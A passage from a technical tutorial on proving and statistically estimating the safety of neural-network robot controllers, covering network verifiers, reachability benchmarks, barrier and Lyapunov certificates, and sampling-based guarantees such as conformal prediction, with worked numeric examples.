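provided λ never has to be cut off at its maximum λ_max. Here λ₀ is its starting value and η the step size. For the circling tasks, d is 25, λ_max is 10, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.005. Three million training steps in episodes of 1,000 steps allow at most 3,000 adjustments, so the bound is 25 + 16.7, or about 42 violating steps per episode. It applies to the average over the whole of training, and the final policy can be worse.

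## Proving safety of the trained network itself

If an engineer can prove that a policy's network is itself safe, the robot needs no filter. The proof requires the network's weights, which are the parameters set by training, and the engineer must repeat it whenever retraining changes them. The network must also be small enough to analyse and use only operations that the verification program supports. Any claim about motion also requires a conformant model of the plant.

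### What a network verifier does

A network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output has a given property for every input in a given set. The set is usually a box, which gives a lower and an upper limit for each input variable. The verifier returns a proof, a counterexample, or "unknown" if it runs out of time.

Take a robot whose motors follow speed commands almost instantly, so that the network directly sets the speed towards the wall. The network receives the distance d in metres and has two hidden units, r₁ and r₂:

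r₁ = ReLU(d − 1), r₂ = ReLU(d − 2), speed = 2r₁ − 2r₂,

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The robot stands still within 1 m of the wall, drives faster the further away it is between 1 and 2 m, and keeps to 2 m/s beyond that. With two units anyone can see this, but a verifier has to work for thousands. Suppose the property to prove is that the speed never exceeds 2.5 m/s at any distance from 0 to 4 m.

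Interval bound propagation computes the range of each layer's values from the ranges in the previous layer. Since d − 1 lies between −1 and 3, r₁ lies between 0 and 3, and r₂ likewise lies between 0 and 2. The speed is therefore at most 2 × 3 − 2 × 0 = 6 m/s. This bound is correct but far too high, because r₁ is 3 only at 4 m from the wall and r₂ is 0 only within 2 m of it.

Linear bound propagation keeps the connection with d. If z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, then ReLU(z) lies between two straight lines:

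αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

For the robot, this gives r₁ ≤ 0.75d and r₂ ≥ α(d − 2), so

speed ≤ 1.5d − 2α(d − 2).

With α = 0, the bound's highest value over all distances is 6 m/s, and with α = 1 it is 4 m/s. With α = 0.75, the terms in d cancel and the bound is 3 m/s at every distance. In a deeper network, the program starts at the output and substitutes such lines backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) say in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on the verifier α,β-CROWN, that this takes about as much computation as one backward pass in training. The verifier can also search for good values of α.

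### Branch and bound

A bound of 3 m/s is too loose to prove a limit of 2.5 m/s, so the verifier splits the input range at 2 m and bounds each part separately. From 0 to 2 m, r₂ is always 0 and the upper line for r₁ becomes 0.5d, so the speed is at most d, and therefore at most 2 m/s. From 2 to 4 m, both units are active and the speed is exactly 2(d − 1) − 2(d − 2) = 2 m/s. The speed is therefore at most 2 m/s over the whole range, which proves the limit.

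If the program still can't verify a part, it splits that part again. α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor. When the network has several inputs, the program must choose which one to split. One rule multiplies the width of each input's range by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and picks the input with the largest product. Before attempting a proof, the program uses gradient descent to search for a counterexample, because a single one would show that the property is false.

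Splitting the input region into smaller boxes works well when the network has only a few inputs. Halving the range of each of 12 state variables once gives 4,096 boxes, and a camera image has thousands of pixels. For networks with many inputs, verifiers instead split on whether a hidden unit is active.

### Why the exact problem is NP-complete

Once every unit in a ReLU network is fixed as active or inactive, the network is a linear function, and a linear program can quickly determine whether any input violates the safety property. But a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete. A method that is fast for every ReLU network would therefore also give fast methods for a large class of famous problems that have no known fast method.

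One of these problems, 3-SAT, is to decide whether yes/no variables can satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C". A network can encode this with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means yes. For each input x, the network computes x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1. For the clause above, it computes ReLU(b − a − c), which for yes/no inputs is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The output is the sum of all these terms, so it is zero only if the inputs satisfy every clause. Proving that the output is always positive therefore means proving that the clauses cannot all be satisfied.

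This result concerns the worst case, and networks used in practice are often easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system with 45 networks of 300 ReLU units each. Their algorithm considers a unit's active and inactive cases separately only when it has to, which avoids checking most of the combinations.

### The verification competition

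VNN-COMP, an annual competition, compares verifiers on common hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools, with α,β-CROWN first, Vibecheck second and PyRAT third. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150.

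The 2026 problems included ACAS Xu and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Verifiers usually check an image classifier only for small changes to one given picture, but a robot policy has to be safe over a whole region of states. The inclusion of VGG-16 therefore does not show that verifiers can handle robot policies of that size.

The competition also revealed a mismatch between proofs and the software that runs on the robot. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but the robot's computer rounds after every operation. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples whose inputs broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and the judges could count both as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy its limits exactly. If its output falls short of a violation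 by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against another tool's proof. Engineers can avoid the problem by proving a stricter limit than they need. In the example above, the proved 2 m/s is 0.5 m/s below the limit, far more than rounding could add in such a small network.

### Network and plant in turn

A limit on the speed command does not show that the robot keeps its distance. Suppose the safety rule is to stay at least 1 m from the wall, and the robot holds each speed command for 0.25 seconds. The next distance is then d − 0.25 × speed. Closed-loop reachability computes the range of possible commands for the current range of distances, then the range of next distances, and so on. With plain intervals and a start between 1.4 and 1.6 m, the result is as follows:

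| Step | Computed range of distances | True range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 to 1.6 m | 1.4 to 1.6 m |
| 1 | 1.1 to 1.4 m | 1.2 to 1.3 m |
| 2 | 0.9 to 1.35 m | 1.1 to 1.15 m |
| 3 | 0.725 to 1.35 m | 1.05 to 1.075 m |
| 8 | −0.15 to 1.35 m | about 1.002 m |

The computed range includes violations of the safety rule after two steps and a collision after eight, although the real robot never comes closer than 1 m. This happens because the calculation treats distance and speed as independent. At each step it combines the smallest distance with the highest speed, even though the network commands that speed only at the largest distance. The resulting range is too wide, and the next step starts from it.

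Keeping the linear relation between distance and speed solves the problem here. Between 1 and 2 m the speed is 2(d − 1), so the next distance is 0.5d + 0.5, which gives the true range at every step. Verification tools also keep such relations, but with more complex representations. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, the sets described earlier for projection filters. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with polynomial models of the plant. Nonlinear dynamics and units that may or may not be active still add some error at each step, so the tools also split the starting set and analyse each part separately.

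### Run times in 2026

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compared four such tools on 12 simulated machines with neural network controllers. The table lists a selection, with the time each of three tools needed for a proof:

| Machine | State variables | Network | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 units | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
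| Attitude control | 6 | 3 layers of 64 | 3 s | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | not proved | no result | not proved |

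Each controller has at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Results barely changed from 2025, apart from some large speed-ups in JuliaReach. The number of state variables alone does not determine how hard a problem is. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 parts, and JuliaReach could prove the property only for starting values within ±0.004 instead of ±0.4. Because six quantities vary, the smaller set has a trillionth of the original volume.

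The navigation and docking controllers were trained with reinforcement learning, while most of the others learned to imitate an existing controller. The docking controller looked stable in simulation, but the reachable set CORA computed for it grew too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety rule, a speed limit that rises in proportion to the distance from the other spacecraft. The rule is nonlinear because speed and distance are each the square root of a sum of squares of state variables. On the navigation task, CORA verified the robust controller, which was trained on sets of states, about 180 times faster than the standard one, which was trained on single points. Engineers who plan to verify a policy therefore have reason to consider verification time when they choose a training method.

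Reachability tools also find real faults. In an aircraft collision-avoidance system that uses nine networks, each with five layers of 20 units, they proved safety for some initial climb rates and found violations for others. CORA confirms a violation by recomputing the simulated run with guaranteed bounds, because an ordinary simulation contains numerical errors.

The way a model represents the controller's timing can change the verification result. Most of the tools correctly modeled the controller as holding each command until its next decision, but immrax can model only a controller that reacts continuously. For a single pendulum, immrax found a violation, whereas the other three tools proved that the controller with held commands was safe.

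### Certificates for unlimited time

A reachability proof applies only up to its time horizon, such as 5 seconds of flight. To cover unlimited time, engineers can look for a certificate, a function whose properties, once verified, imply safety.

A barrier certificate h has to satisfy the same discrete-time condition as a control barrier function. For every state x where h is non-negative, with x′ as the next state under the trained policy, it requires

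h(x′) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

Here no filter enforces the condition, so the network's own actions must satisfy it in every such state.

For the robot, take h = d − 1 and γ = 0.5. The condition then requires

0.5(d − 1) − 0.5r₁ + 0.5r₂ ≥ 0.

At any distance of 1 m or more, r₁ equals d − 1, so the first two terms cancel and leave 0.5r₂, which is never negative. A robot that starts at least 1 m from the wall therefore never comes closer than 1 m. The interval calculation above could not prove this for even two steps.

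A Lyapunov function V, the energy-like function introduced earlier, also shows that the machine approaches a target state if V shrinks by a fixed share at every step:

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), with κ > 0.

For the robot, V = d − 1 works for starts between 1 and 4 m. Within 2 m of the wall, V halves at each step. Farther away, it falls by 0.5 per step from a value of at most 3, so V always loses at least a sixth of its value per step. After 20 steps, or 5 seconds, the robot is within 0.08 m of its stopping point.

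For a real machine, V or h is often itself a neural network. A verifier can treat it, the policy and the plant model as one large function and bound the whole condition. But the condition should hold only inside an invariant set {V < ρ}, which is rarely a box. Demanding it throughout a surrounding box B usually fails, even if the certificate is valid. The tutorial by Li and colleagues therefore has the verifier prove, for every x in B, that

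V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x′ lies in B.

States outside the invariant set pass the check automatically. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) describes how to find the largest provable ρ by bisection. If verification succeeds at ρ = 1 and fails at ρ = 2, the program tries ρ = 1.5.

V and its decrease are both zero at the target state, so even a tiny error in the bounds makes the check fail nearby. The same paper uses α,β-CROWN to split the box at the target, which gives tighter bounds around it. Other proofs leave out a small region around the target and show that the machine enters this region and stays there, but not that it reaches the target exactly.

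The proof can also account for disturbances. Suppose a disturbance can add at most ν to V per step, so that V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ν. The machine then stays in the invariant set if ν/κ ≤ ρ. For example, with κ = 0.2 and ν = 0.1, ρ must be at least 0.5. From V = 0.5, the next value is at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5.

### Supermartingales for random dynamics

If gusts or the policy's own noise have a known probability distribution, insisting on a decrease in every case may be too strict. A supermartingale certificate requires it only on average. The function B is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and from every other state satisfies

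E[B(x′)] ≤ B(x),

where E is the average over the random outcomes. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of B at the start.

Suppose a robot moves one cell away from a wall with probability 80% at each step and one cell towards it with probability 20%. If k is its distance in cells, B = 0.25ᵏ satisfies the condition, because

0.8 × 0.25ᵏ⁺¹ + 0.2 × 0.25ᵏ⁻¹ = 0.25ᵏ.

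B is 1 at the wall, so a robot that starts five cells away has a probability of at most 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, of ever hitting it. This probabilistic guarantee has no time limit, but it depends on the 80% being correct.

The check is harder than for a Lyapunov function because the verifier has to bound the average of B over the possible next states, instead of its value at a single next state. It can do this by dividing the possible noise values into cells, finding the highest B for each cell, and adding these values weighted by the cells' probabilities. The number of cells grows quickly with the number of random quantities.

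### The loop of learner and verifier

Engineers rarely guess a certificate for a complex policy, but they can search for one using counterexample-guided synthesis. A learner trains a policy and a candidate certificate, and a verifier looks for a state that violates the certificate's conditions. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its training data and tries again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no such state exists.

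Suppose the learner's first network for the robot is

speed = 5 × ReLU(d − 1) − 5 × ReLU(d − 1.4),

which reaches 2 m/s at only 1.4 m from the wall. A test at 1, 2, 3 and 4 m finds no problem, because the barrier condition holds at all four distances. It fails at every distance between 1 and 2 m. The verifier might return d = 1.4 m, from which the robot moves 0.5 m in one step and ends up 0.9 m from the wall. After more training with this state, the learner might arrive at the gentler network from before, which passes.

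The final proof does not depend on how the learner found its candidate, because a correct verifier rejects any false certificate. However, a poor learner can slow the search, and the loop may never end, either because no valid certificate of the chosen form exists or because the verifier's bounds are too loose to confirm one.

Certified training reduces the second problem by including the verifier's bounds in the training objective. The program divides the state space into boxes, computes a guaranteed lower bound on the condition in each, and adjusts the weights to raise the negative bounds. It splits boxes whose bounds stay negative. Li and colleagues report in their tutorial that, in one comparison using a quadrotor moving in a plane, α,β-CROWN verified the resulting model five times faster than one trained on counterexamples.

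### S²Diff: a certificate without a check

*Safe and Stable Control via Lyapunov-Guided Diffusion Models* (Cheng, Tang and Yang, 2025) describes S²Diff, a diffusion planner that shows the difference between training a certificate and checking one. S²Diff uses a known model of the machine and a neural network V that combines a Lyapunov function with a barrier. V should be at most c in safe states and above c in unsafe ones, and in every state some action should make V fall at a rate of at least λV. The planner generates trajectories by denoising, using V to steer them towards safe motion, and then uses the trajectories as data to improve V.

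Training penalises violations of the conditions only at sampled states, although the paper describes the resulting control sequences as "guaranteed to be safe and stable". In tests on uniformly random states, the required decrease failed at 0.5% of states for a Segway and 2.4% for a model of an F-16. By the definition above, V is therefore not a Lyapunov function on the whole state set, and a verifier checking the decrease there should reject it.

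Cheng and colleagues argue that a finite number of samples can never establish the conditions everywhere. This is true of samples, but a verifier bounds whole boxes, and finitely many boxes can cover the entire set. They also prove a theorem that tolerates violations. If the bad region has a volume below ε and the state has n variables, then

V(xₜ) ≤ e^(−λ₁t) V(x₀) + Mε^(1/n),

where λ₁ and M are positive constants. The last term shrinks very slowly when there are many variables. For the F-16, n is 16. If the whole state set has volume 1, a violation rate of 2.4% gives 0.024^(1/16) ≈ 0.79. To reduce this factor to 0.1, the rate would have to fall to 10⁻¹⁶.

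The theorem is also weaker on safety than on stability. If the machine starts near the border of the safe set, where V(x₀) is close to c, the right-hand side exceeds c, so the bound allows the machine to become unsafe. The bad region can also be dangerous even when its volume is small. In a 16-dimensional cube, a layer that covers the entire surface and is 0.08% as thick as the cube's side takes up 2.4% of the volume, but every trajectory that leaves the cube has to cross it.

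On the four tasks for which the researchers averaged safety rates, 98.75% of S²Diff's trajectories were safe, compared with 73.75% for a diffusion planner without the learned V and 78.75% for a controller based on quadratic programs. The researchers used 20 starting states per task. For a quadrotor moving in a plane, S²Diff's safety rate was 95%, or 19 of 20 trajectories. The learned V is a useful guide for the planner, but any claim about new runs has to come from statistics (see "Statistical guarantees from test runs").

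### Why diffusion policies are harder to verify

ARCH-COMP 2026 includes no verified diffusion policy, since all its controllers are feedforward networks that compute an action in one pass. A proof for a small diffusion policy may exist elsewhere, but several obstacles make it hard to verify one of practical size.

The policy applies its network once per denoising step, so with 10 steps the verifier has to analyse a chain ten times as deep as the network. If each chunk of actions lasts 0.8 seconds, a proof for 5 seconds of motion covers seven chunks and 70 passes, with the plant's motion in between. Each denoising step also subtracts the network's noise estimate from the network's own input. The same pattern made the intervals grow in the wall example, where the first step widened the range by a factor of 1.5. If every denoising step did the same, the range would grow 58-fold over 10 steps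 and by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷ over 100. Linear bounds slow this growth but do not stop it.

The random noise that a diffusion model starts from adds inputs that a proof has to cover. A chunk of eight actions with two numbers each starts as 16 random numbers. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the engineer has to choose a box, for example four standard deviations either side of zero. In about 0.1% of chunks, at least one of the 16 numbers falls outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover those chunks. Halving each of the 16 ranges gives 65,536 boxes for every box of observations. A sampler that adds fresh noise between its 10 steps uses 160 random numbers per chunk, so halving each range gives 2¹⁶⁰ boxes.

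Even tight bounds can make a safe policy look dangerous. If the policy passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the smallest box around all its possible motions also contains the path through the obstacle. The verifier has to split the set of starting noise finely enough to separate the two groups of motions. But a continuous network can't jump from one side to the other, so there may be a narrow band of starting noise between the two groups that leads into the obstacle. If there is, no amount of splitting will produce a safety proof.

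## Statistical guarantees from test runs

An engineer can run a diffusion policy on a robot even if the policy is too large for a verifier and nobody has modelled the robot's dynamics. The methods below work from recordings of such runs and treat both the policy and the robot as black boxes. Their guarantees are probabilistic and cover new runs only if those come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

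### Counting clean runs

Suppose each run ends in a collision with an unknown probability p, independently of all other runs. The probability of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1 in 1,000 or higher, 2,995 clean runs would have a probability of at most 0.999²⁹⁹⁵, which is just under 5%. An engineer who observes 2,995 clean runs can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that p is below 1 in 1,000. In general, a claim with confidence 1 − β takes

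n ≥ ln(β)/ln(1 − p) ≈ ln(1/β)/p

clean runs, or about 3/p for 95% confidence. A failure rate below one in a million takes about 3.0 million. At one minute per run, the first claim takes 50 hours of testing and the second 5.7 years. Higher confidence is much cheaper. Raising it from 95% to 99.9999% for the first claim takes 13,809 runs, less than five times as many.

The formula does not depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables, so it applies to a diffusion policy as well as to a thermostat. The 95% describes the test's reliability, and a robot with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 still passes about one time in 20. The engineer also has to decide before testing how many collisions to allow. A test that allows one collision needs 4,742 runs to support the same claim, so 2,995 runs with one collision are not enough.

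### Testing for rare failures

Importance sampling makes failures more frequent in a simulator and then corrects the estimated failure rate for the change. Suppose a robot crashes only if the floor is slippery at all three places, and each place is slippery with an independent probability of 1%. Its failure rate is 0.01³, or one in a million. If the engineer raises each probability to 50%, one run in eight ends in a crash. The engineer then weights each crash by its real probability divided by its probability in the test, here (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008. The average over all runs is 0.000008/8, again one in a million. With 1,000 runs, the estimate has a standard error of about 8%, and ordinary testing would need 143 million runs to be as precise.

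The correction works only if the 1% is right. If the true probability is 2%, the failure rate is eight times as high. The estimate can also miss other causes of failure. For example, if sunlight blinds the distance sensor in one run out of 10,000 and always causes a crash, there is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 runs includes this case. The estimate then stays near one in a million, although the true rate is a hundred times as high.

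Multilevel splitting estimates the rate of rare failures without requiring the engineer to know their cause. The simulator saves the state of every run that comes within a set distance of an obstacle, such as 1 m, starts many copies from there with fresh random disturbances, and keeps those that come within 0.5 m. If 10% of the runs pass each of six such stages and the last stage is a collision, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The method works badly if near misses and collisions have different causes.

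In an adaptive search, an optimiser uses the results of earlier tests to choose each new one, for example to make the smallest distance to the wall as small as possible. It often finds failures quickly, and a single failure refutes a claim that the robot never collides. But a search that finds no failures gives no bound on the failure rate. Suppose a slippery patch is equally likely to begin anywhere within 10 m of the wall, and the robot crashes only if it begins between 1.20 and 1.21 m away. The failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If the robot also comes fairly close to the wall when the patch is 3 m away, the optimiser may concentrate 10,000 tests there and find no crash. Putting n = 10,000 into the formula would wrongly imply a failure rate below 0.03%, less than a third of the true one, because the formula requires tests drawn at random from the conditions of real operation and the optimiser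 chose these to minimise the distance to the wall.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns errors measured on past runs into a safety margin for the next one. Take a robot that predicts the path of a pedestrian and plans around it. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give the standard procedure, here with 199 calibration runs and a permitted miss rate α of 5%:

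1. Finish training the predictor and do not change it afterwards.
2. Record N = 199 new runs. For each, compute the largest distance between the predicted and the actual position at any time step.
3. Sort these errors and take the one with rank ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here the rank is 200 × 0.95 = 190.
4. If the 190th smallest error is 0.4 m, plan a route that stays 0.4 m further from the predicted path than the safety rule requires.

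The proof is a ranking argument. If the new run comes from the same distribution as the other 199, its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the joint ranking. It exceeds the margin only if it is among the ten largest, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. The argument holds for any predictor, but a poor predictor produces a large margin. With fewer than 19 runs, the required rank is higher than the number of errors, so no finite margin gives a 95% guarantee.

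Because step 2 takes the largest error in each run, the margin holds at all time steps at once. If the engineer calibrated 20 time steps separately, the 5% miss rates could add up to 100%. But predictions far ahead are the least accurate, and they inflate the margin for the next moment too. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides each error by the typical error for its time step before taking the maximum. With typical errors of 0.1 m one second ahead and 0.3 m three seconds ahead, a calibrated factor of 2 gives margins of 0.2 m and 0.6 m.

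### What the 95% covers

The 95% probability is over both the calibration runs and the new run, so it is an average over possible data sets, like the coverage bound for conformant models. Across different sets of 199 calibration runs, the true coverage varies around 95% with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also use a version that holds for the data set at hand with confidence 1 − δ. It replaces α in the ranking with α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)). For 5% misses and 95% confidence, this requires at least 600 runs, because with fewer the replacement value is negative. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution needs fewer runs. It selects the 195th smallest of the 199 errors instead of the 190th, so the stronger guarantee requires a somewhat larger margin.

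The 95% is also an average over situations, so all the misses may occur in one place, such as a busy doorway. The guarantee covers one new run, and over 100 further runs about five will exceed the margin on average. Not all of these end in a collision, because the pedestrian may step away from the robot. Finally, the margin concerns only the pedestrian. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that the robot's own dynamics are known exactly and that a route with the required margin exists. (For such margins with a diffusion policy, see "Keeping a robot safe and able to finish its task under a diffusion policy".)

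### The scenario approach and one-step certificates

Instead of a single margin, an engineer can fit a whole function to random samples and bound how often it will fail on new ones. This is the scenario approach. An optimiser chooses m parameters so that a constraint holds on N independent samples. If the problem is convex, then with confidence 1 − β a new sample violates the constraint with probability at most α, provided that

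N ≥ (2/α)(ln(1/β) + m).

Statements of this form are called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). With high confidence over the sampled data, the result is right except in a small share of cases. A function with more parameters requires more samples, because a flexible function can fit the samples but be wrong elsewhere.

*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) applies this to barrier certificates for a machine with unknown dynamics and unknown random disturbances. The claim is that, with confidence 1 − δ, from at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of the states in the safe set, the machine will still be in the safe set one step later with probability at least 1 − α₂. The paper derives three methods from two sampling procedures.

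The first method records one step from each of N random states. The function h is a polynomial with non-negative coefficients inside the safe set and −1 outside it, and the optimiser looks for coefficients with h(x′) ≥ γh(x) on every recorded step, where x′ is the next state. The required number is

N ≥ (2/(α₁α₂))(ln(1/δ) + m + 1).

The product α₁α₂ appears because, if the violation rate over all states and disturbances is at most α₁α₂, at most a fraction α₁ of the states can have a risk of α₂ or more. With α₁ = α₂ = 5% and δ = 10⁻⁶, a system with two state variables requires 15,053 samples and one with seven requires 114,253, because the number of polynomial coefficients doubles with each additional state variable.

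For this choice of h, the method only checks whether any recorded step leaves the safe set. If none does, setting h to zero throughout the set satisfies every constraint, and if one does, no choice of coefficients can satisfy them all. The zero-failure formula therefore supports the same safety claim with 5,520 samples, regardless of the number of variables.

The second method draws M random disturbances for each of N states, which requires a simulator or a machine that the engineer can reset to the same state. In the example with two variables, it needs 3,764 states with 45 disturbances each. That is fewer states than the first method needs, but about 169,000 steps in total. With 1,000 states, the first method guaranteed an 80% probability of staying safe at the next step for 80% of states. The second method, with ten disturbances per state, raised that probability to 96%.

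These two methods fail as soon as one sampled step leaves the safe set. The third requires only that a function h, which is at least 1 outside the safe set, rises by no more than λ per step on average. The probability of being safe at the next step is then at least 1 − h(x) − λ, which can differ from state to state. The published examples needed between 340 and 1,357 disturbances per state to estimate the averages. In a model of two interacting species, the method guaranteed a safety probability of at least 29.9% for one state, compared with an estimate of 44.5% from a million simulated steps.

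Wu and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learning policy in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car had to stay 5 to 15 m behind another whose speed varied at random between 45 and 75 km/h, with a relative speed of at most 20 km/h. The first two methods gave no certificate even when α₁ and α₂ were far above 5%. This is unsurprising because the safe set is not invariant. For example, a car 5.1 m behind another and closing at 20 km/h will soon be too close. The third method gave a lower bound on next-step safety that averaged 84% over evenly spread states and never exceeded 94%. The bound is valid for about 95% of states.

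### LUCID: a bound for a whole run

Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, in *LUCID*, a paper from the AAAI conference of 2026, describe a tool that bounds the risk over T steps from every state in a starting set. The user supplies recorded steps (state, action and next state), the starting set, the unsafe set and T. LUCID looks for a supermartingale certificate B like those in the previous section, except that B may rise by up to c per step on average. If B is at most η in the starting set, the probability of staying safe for T steps is at least

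1 − (η + cT).

The average of B at the next state can't be computed directly because the dynamics are unknown. LUCID estimates it as a weighted sum of the values of B at the recorded next states. The weights come from a Gaussian kernel, a measure of similarity that falls with distance, so steps recorded near the current state count most. In the tool's one-dimensional example, two states 0.1 apart have a similarity of only 8%. LUCID then writes B as a sum of a few sine and cosine waves, which makes all the conditions linear in the unknown coefficients. A linear program finds coefficients that satisfy the conditions on a grid of points, with a small extra margin to cover the states in between.

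| Benchmark | Steps T | Grid points | Computing time | Guaranteed safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, 1 variable | 15 | 300 | 1 s | 93.07% |
| Barr2, 2 variables | 5 | 330² | 4 min 38 s | 63.17% |
| Barr3, 2 variables | 5 | 330² | 3 min 20 s | 51.63% |
| Car overtaking under a neural network | 5 | 70³ | 93 min 56 s | 53.66% |

In simulations from selected starting states, the systems stayed safe about 95 to 100% of the time, so the bounds are loose. In the linear system, each step halves the state and adds noise with a variance of 0.01. From the worst starting state, 0.5, reaching the unsafe region at 0.9 in one step would take noise of more than six standard deviations. The true risk over 15 steps is below one in a billion, but LUCID's upper bound is 7%. Since c is 0.004 for this system, the guarantee would also fall to zero after about 250 steps. The grid also limits how many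 variables LUCID can handle, as it does in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

LUCID assumes that the sensors measure the full state and that the recorded steps are independent draws from the whole state space. Casablanca and colleagues can allow for error in its estimate of the average by enlarging the set of distributions that B must cover, but the user has to choose how much to enlarge it. For Barr2 and Barr3, with 1,000 samples each, they certified safety only for the estimate built from the data, so the figures of 63% and 52% are not yet guarantees for the systems themselves.

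### Reachable sets from a diffusion model

Diffusion models can also be used to analyze safety. In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) train one on recorded states to learn where a system can be at each time step. To test whether a state is reachable, they add a little noise to it and measure how well the network recovers that noise. The error is small for states like those in the data and large for others. They use separate runs to calibrate an error threshold for each time step, and the states within the threshold form the predicted reachable set. With confidence 1 − δ, the set at each of the K time steps misses a new state with probability at most α. This confidence covers all K steps together because the method allows the calibration at each step to fail with probability at most δ/K.

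Huang and colleagues used α = 0.1% and δ = 20%, so the confidence is only 80%. In the table, overlap is the area that the predicted and reference sets share, divided by the total area they cover together.

| System | State variables | Recorded runs | Measured miss rate | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator | 2 | 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 0.887 |
| Planar quadrotor, position and height after 5 s | 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.091% | 0.827 |
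| Gray-Scott chemical reaction | 8,192 | 10,000 | 0.008% | not computed |

An older polynomial method reached overlaps of only 0.381 and 0.583 on the first two. The quality of the diffusion model affects only how tight the set is. With ten training runs instead of a million, the overlap for the oscillator fell to 0.070, but the miss rate stayed at 0.08%.

The theorem does not cover the third system unless Huang and colleagues calibrated it differently from their description. The system has 50 time steps, so each threshold needs a confidence of 1 − 0.2/50 = 99.6%. By the zero-failure formula, this takes at least 5,519 calibration runs, even if none of them misses. According to their description, they set aside 20% of the runs for calibration, which is 2,000 for this system. In 500 repetitions with different splits of the data, 491 met the 0.1% limit, which is good empirical evidence but not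 a formal guarantee.

None of the three systems has a learned controller. Using a predicted set to rule out collisions also requires proving that every state inside an obstacle lies outside the set. Testing one state is easy, but covering all of them requires bounding a large network over a whole region, the problem discussed in the previous section.

### Runs that are not independent

Suppose a robot fails every run on days when the floor is damp, and it completes 3,000 one-minute runs without failure over ten days. Those runs contain only ten independent observations of the floor. Ten days without failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the floor is damp on fewer than 26% of days. The straightforward fix is to count days instead of runs, but supporting the 1 in 1,000 claim then takes more than eight years of testing. Casablanca and colleagues point to theory for dependent data, which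 treats a long recording as a smaller number of independent samples but requires an assumption about how quickly the influence of the system's past fades.

The one-step methods and LUCID need steps from states drawn at random across the whole safe set. On a real robot, collecting them would include driving fast right next to a wall. The data therefore usually come from a simulator, in which case the guarantee applies to the simulator rather than the robot.

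### Surroundings that react to the robot

A conformal margin can invalidate its own guarantee by changing the behaviour it was calibrated on. If a small margin leads a car to pass closer to pedestrians than it did in the calibration runs, they may step back or hesitate, and those runs no longer represent how pedestrians move. Recalibrating changes the margin and therefore the car's behaviour, which can make the new calibration runs unrepresentative too.

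Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues resolve this circular dependence by updating the plan in stages. They start with a margin large enough to always be safe, for example 2 m, run the plan several times and calibrate a new margin from the recorded paths. Before changing the plan, they increase this margin by β times the largest change in any of the car's commands, where β bounds how strongly the pedestrian's path can respond to such a change. If the calibrated margin is 0.4 m, β is 0.5 m per m/s² and the new plan changes the acceleration by at most 0.2 m/s², the next margin is 0.5 m.

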